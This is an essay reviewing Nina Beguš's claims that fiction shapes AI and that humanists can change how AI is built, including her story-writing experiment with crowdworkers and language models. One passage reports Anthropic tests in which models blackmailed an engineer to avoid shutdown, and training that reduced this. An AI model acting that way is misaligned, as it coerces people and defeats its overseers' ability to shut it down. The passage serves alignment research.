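Critics of collaboration fear that humanists who work with AI companies will end up serving them. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, a lecture at the University of Washington, Emily Bender (2026) urges humanities scholars to speak up about exploitative labour and environmental damage, and to resist calls to use AI in their teaching and research. She also tells them to resist the "logic of domains", the habit of treating computing as the general method and every other field as a domain that supplies it with problems. A humanist who joins an AI project as its expert on stories could easily end up supplying problems in this way.

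*Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* describes a different danger, which it calls extraction. Its authors borrow the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò's idea of elite capture, in which powerful institutions celebrate a group's contribution while taking control of the resources that sustain it. An AI company could praise the humanities and adopt their ideas while the departments that produced those ideas shrink. Humanities researchers already teach more than their technical colleagues, earn less and have fewer sources of funding. The authors therefore say that technical partners should credit humanists as co-authors, include their time, students and staff in research and corporate grants, and give them leadership positions in any project that claims to engage with history or culture.

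Beguš's reply has to be inferred from her wider argument that both sides are at fault and that critics who stay outside arrive too late. She also writes that responsibility for these technologies is "too big for the technologists to bear it alone". This is a good answer to the view that humanists should have nothing to do with building AI, but it would be a bad arrangement for them to share responsibility without any power over the decisions.

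The ICML workshop offers some evidence that scholars can collaborate with AI companies without being silenced. Klein, Martin and Antoniak had co-authored a paper attacking corporate control of AI and calling for resistance to harmful systems, and they still took part in an event that Google DeepMind helped lead. But all three have university posts, and a day of talks is a much smaller concession for a company than cancelling a product. Beguš asks for mutual respect between humanists and technologists, but independent funding and the right to publish unwelcome findings would put scholars in a much stronger position to disagree.

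## Whether fiction shapes AI and humanists can change it

Beguš's proposal rests on the factual claims that fiction has shaped AI and that humanists can change how engineers build it. Fiction could shape AI in two separate ways. A designer might see a film and try to build the machine in it, or a developer might train a model on novels and scripts, from which the model would learn how artificial people in stories talk and behave. The second way doesn't require anyone at the company to read fiction, so evidence for it doesn't show that fiction influences designers.

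### What designers say

Beguš's evidence about designers is mostly their own testimony. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot Replika, said of Spike Jonze's film, "We wanted to build Her." Amit Singhal, who led Google's search engine in its early days, took inspiration from the ship's computer in *Star Trek*. When he left the company, he wrote that his "dream Star Trek computer is becoming a reality".

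Both were talking about products that already existed. Someone who has to explain a chatbot to a journalist will naturally mention a film everyone knows, and a company has commercial reasons to build a search engine that answers questions. Better evidence would be a record from before the company settled on the design, or a feature that is hard to explain without the film.

Beguš, too, treats Kuyda's remark with some caution. She reads it as describing an aspiration and a confirmation that Replika was on the right track, not necessarily the source of the idea. In *Nina Begus on artificial humanities, AI archetypes, limiting and productive metaphors*, she says technologists describe such films as having "affirmed their product development trajectory". A film that affirms a plan can still matter, because it may win over investors or discourage a team from considering alternatives. But it didn't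 start the plan, and a better film might not have changed it, which is awkward for Beguš because she hopes better stories will lead to different machines.

The book's best example of fiction shaping AI is the voice of OpenAI's assistant. In May 2024 Scarlett Johansson, who plays the AI in *Her*, said that OpenAI had asked to license her voice for the assistant and that she had refused. The company then used a voice called Sky, which she found "eerily similar" to her own. A week before her statement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted the single word "her". Altman replied that the company had cast Sky's voice actor before contacting Johansson and had never intended a resemblance, and he withdrew the voice. Even if he was right about Sky, the request to Johansson and the post are hard to explain without the film. But both concern how the assistant sounded, and OpenAI had already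 decided to build a machine that people could talk to.

Robots' faces offer similar evidence. Hanson Robotics based its robot Sophia partly on Audrey Hepburn, who played Eliza Doolittle on screen. Ricky Ma, a programmer in Hong Kong, built a robot in Scarlett Johansson's likeness in his spare time. Film clearly influenced how these robots looked, but their builders may have cared more about a famous actress than about the story she appeared in.

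Technology also influences fiction. In Auguste Villiers de l'Isle-Adam's novel *The Future Eve* (1886), a fictional Thomas Edison builds an android to replace his friend's fiancée. Villiers began the book after Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone and the real Edison invented the phonograph. Beguš calls the inspiration "clear". When fiction resembles technology, the fiction may therefore have copied the technology.

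Beguš's account of Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer in the 1830s, shows how easily a biographical detail can be mistaken for a cause. As a boy, Babbage saw a silver automaton of a dancing woman. He later bought it and displayed it at home beside his calculating machines. Beguš thinks such encounters prepared the ground for Pygmalion-like ideas about AI, but she also says that Babbage wanted his engine purely for calculation. Although he evidently loved the automaton, it did not influence the computer he designed.

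Isabella Hermann, who has written about AI in science fiction, objects to reading these stories as guides to technology. As Beguš reports the argument, science fiction is driven by the need for drama, and its machines are metaphors that shouldn't be taken as descriptions of real ones. Beguš replies that representations differ from the technology but are intertwined with it, and that they are "too powerful to be disregarded as mere dreams". She thinks they also show how people relate to a technology and how they could relate to it differently.

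Hermann and Beguš can both be right, since Hermann asks whether the stories are accurate and Beguš asks whether people act on them. A designer who copies an inaccurate story would benefit from a colleague who knows why the writer made the machine that way. But Hermann's point is a stronger objection to Beguš's hope that fiction will help engineers imagine nonhuman machines, because drama needs characters an audience can care about. Alex Garland later gave a similar reason for leaving the robot's-eye scene out of *Ex Machina*, saying it might have made viewers "double down" on seeing Ava as a "cold robot", which was not how he saw her. If filmmakers keep making such choices, their films will offer engineers few alternatives to the humanlike machine.

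### Stories in the training text

Developers have trained language models on fiction since the first GPT. Roland and So's *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained that model on BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 novels, including plenty of romance and fantasy. Google then used the same novels and Wikipedia to train its model BERT. Researchers liked the collection partly because it contained whole texts with their sentences in order, a practical reason unrelated to how novelists portray robots.

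To find out what the novels contributed, Roland and So compare two versions of BERT, a language model that guesses hidden words from the words on either side. One learned only from Wikipedia, and the other learned from Wikipedia and the novels. They find that fiction has a significant effect on how a model produces characters, and that its greatest contribution is the ability to invent plausible people. They argue that the voice people now hear from language models comes partly from fiction. If so, novels helped make chatbots humanlike without any designer having to model them on a fictional woman. However, BERT is very different from today's chatbots because it doesn't hold conversations.

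When asked in the Nautilus interview, Beguš said she shared the computer scientist Hany Farid's concern that models trained on *The Terminator* and on HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, have begun to act as if they were supposed to behave that way.

Research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supports the concern. In earlier tests, the company put models into invented dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Teaching Claude Why*. They think that Claude's safety training, which was mostly ordinary chats, had not prepared it for situations where it could act on its own, so it treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved the way it had learned that AIs behave in such stories. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude,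 which fits this explanation.

They then tried to change the expectation with fiction. They had a language model write stories about AIs that behaved according to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The stories were openly fictional and did not target the situations in the tests. The researchers trained one model on 14 million tokens (word pieces) of these stories, followed by a general set of chats. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained only on the chats. Training on a larger collection that also included documents about the constitution reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, but how much of that drop came from the stories is unclear.

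The experiment shows that stories about well-behaved AIs can improve a model's conduct. It is less direct evidence that old science fiction caused the bad conduct. Kutasov and colleagues call that only the most likely explanation. Other kinds of training text can also work. In another experiment, they reduced misconduct on their tests to about zero by training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the AI advised a user about an ethical dilemma.

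All this work used older models, and the effects of such training do not always carry over to other situations. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on dilemmas much like those in the tests, it behaved better on the tests but not on separate audits. Training on the stories, the constitution documents and the advice conversations did improve behavior in situations unlike the ones they described.

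None of this supports the claim about designers. A model can learn blackmail from a thriller that its makers have never heard of, and Kuyda could have set out to build *Her* with a model that was not trained on the script. The remedies also differ. A developer can add better stories to the training text with an afternoon of computing, but this would not stop the developer from selling the model as a girlfriend.

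### The story-writing experiment

The second claim, that humanists can change how AI is built, depends heavily on one experiment. In *Experimental narratives*, Beguš (2023) asked people and language models to continue the same two story prompts. In one, a human creates an artificial human and falls in love with it. In the other, a second human falls in love with it. She left out names and genders so that the writers would have to supply them.

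The human writers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. All 250 were from the United States and spoke English as their first language. Beguš asked them for 150 to 500 words and then for details about their characters and influences. Eight wrote reflections instead of fiction, and eleven mixed in material from the web. The models used their default settings, except for ten extra Llama 3 stories that the table leaves out.

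| Writers | Date | Stories | Women as creators | Same-sex relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | June 2019 | 250 | 10% | 7% |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 40 | 5% | none |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 40 | 53% | 25% |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | May 2024 | 40 | 65% | 3% |

Beguš read the stories for plot, setting and narrative skill. She also used logistic regression, a statistical method, to estimate how factors such as the prompt or the writer's age affected the odds of a character being a given gender. The prompt had the largest effect. Human writers and the GPT models were both more likely to make the artificial human female when its creator was also its lover.

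Every story, whether by a crowdworker or a GPT model, presented the creation as a feat of science or technology. The crowdworkers' stories were more varied, with 25 about loneliness and 11 about grief. In one of the best, Lindsey builds a perfect man who does the laundry, and Tom builds a perfect woman who never complains about his hours. The two creations meet while shopping and leave their makers for each other.

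The GPT stories usually began "Once upon a time" in an invented city with a brilliant scientist, and ended with a moral such as "love knows no boundaries". They had little dialogue and never mentioned race. When Beguš asked GPT-4 about the race of its characters, it made one half Irish, to suggest passion, and half African, to suggest resilience. GPT-4 gave women more of the traditionally male roles than people did, but the GPT models still mentioned beauty 19 times for female artificial humans and three times for male ones. Llama 3's stories were almost indistinguishable from GPT-4's.

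Beguš concludes that the stories confirm how deeply the Pygmalion myth has entered the imagination of both people and models. The experiment is weak evidence for this because her prompts already contain the plot, so anyone who follows them will write about a person who loves an artificial human. The details the writers added are more informative. For example, about 69% of the crowdworkers' artificial humans were female. Only ten of the 250 crowdworkers named *Her* as an influence, although people may absorb a story without remembering it.

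When Beguš gave the GPT models passages with a character's name hidden, they could supply the name for many Pygmalion-like works, including the scripts of *Her* and *Ex Machina*, which shows that they had learned the stories. Yet GPT-4 departed from the traditional casting more often than people did. Beguš assumes that OpenAI had trained it to be more egalitarian. If she is right, a developer can override a pattern inherited from fiction.

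The blandness also depended partly on how she used the models. Christoph Heilig responded to the study by customizing GPT-4 and prompting it more skillfully. His version produced a scene in which an engineer tests her android with a slice of home-baked bread. Beguš thought the results matched the better crowdworkers' stories, though not professional fiction.

These findings describe models from 2023 and 2024, and later research only partly supports them. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* reviews the newer work. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found that models repeat plot elements from one story to the next, whereas human plots rarely recur. Zhang and colleagues found that year that models produce less variety than human writers, and that larger models sometimes produce less than smaller ones. But the paper's own experiment, which gave models invented author biographies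 and compared the results with prestigious novels, found the AI texts less alike than the human ones. Their vocabulary distinguished them only weakly from human writing. The studies measured different things, and a detailed biography gives a model more to work with than a two-sentence prompt. The sameness Beguš found probably still describes what many casual users get, but not what models can do.

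### Looking for a changed design

In her book, Beguš calls the experiment an example of how the humanities can "directly affect the creation of LLMs". In the paper, she states a more modest aim, to provide "a comparative ground" for developing machines' storytelling. A developer could, for example, turn her list of telltale faults into a scoring guide for new models. But to show a direct effect, somebody would have to change the training data, tuning or tests because of her findings. When she tried GPT-4 again in May 2024, it wrote more dialogue and sometimes set its stories in real places, but she doesn't attribute these changes to her study. Other scholars have cited the study, including Roland and So, who list it among experiments on how models might steer users towards social stereotypes.

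Beguš's next project, the essay collection *First Encounters with AI*, is aimed at writers and readers. She asked 16 writers, including Sheila Heti, Ken Liu and Ted Chiang, to reflect on AI's arrival in their profession, and told Dawson in April 2026 that the book would come out in October. Many of the essays argue that AI lacks a body, emotions and experience, and Liu proposes leaving imitation to machines and interpretation to people. This is a reasonable defence of human writing, but it describes AI by what it lacks compared with a person, which is the habit Beguš wants engineers to give up. The book may persuade the public that writers belong in the discussion, but it is less likely to help engineers decide what to build.

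She also leads a research group on artificial humanities at Berkeley, with students and outside collaborators, and founded an organization called InterpretAI. She is most likely to affect a product through her consultations with AI companies. She told Dawson that companies are trying to decide which metaphor to adopt for their systems. A literary scholar could help with that decision.

There is, however, no documented case of a company changing a design decision because of Beguš's work. She names no feature, dataset or training method that came out differently, and no developer has publicly credited her with such a change. Companies often keep such advice confidential, and her book is only a year old, so she may have had influence that outsiders can't see. But she is wrong to present the direct effect as something the experiment has already demonstrated.

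Anthropic's research supports her general idea better than her own experiment does. When Kutasov and colleagues prepared the conversations about ethical dilemmas, the most important step was having a model rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, the rate of misconduct was 19 times as high. Careful rewriting, a familiar skill in the humanities, measurably changed how an AI behaved. Amanda Askell, who co-wrote the paper, is a philosopher, so people with humanities training can evidently take part in such work. But philosophers already worked on ethics at AI companies, and a language model wrote the stories and did the revising.

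A developer could test whether literary scholars would produce better training stories than engineers. Scholars could write the instructions for generating the stories and edit a sample, since nobody is going to commission 14 million tokens of fiction, more than a hundred novels, from human authors. The developer could then compare the resulting model with one trained on the engineers' version. If the scholars' model behaved better in situations that neither group had planned for, that would show the direct effect Beguš describes.
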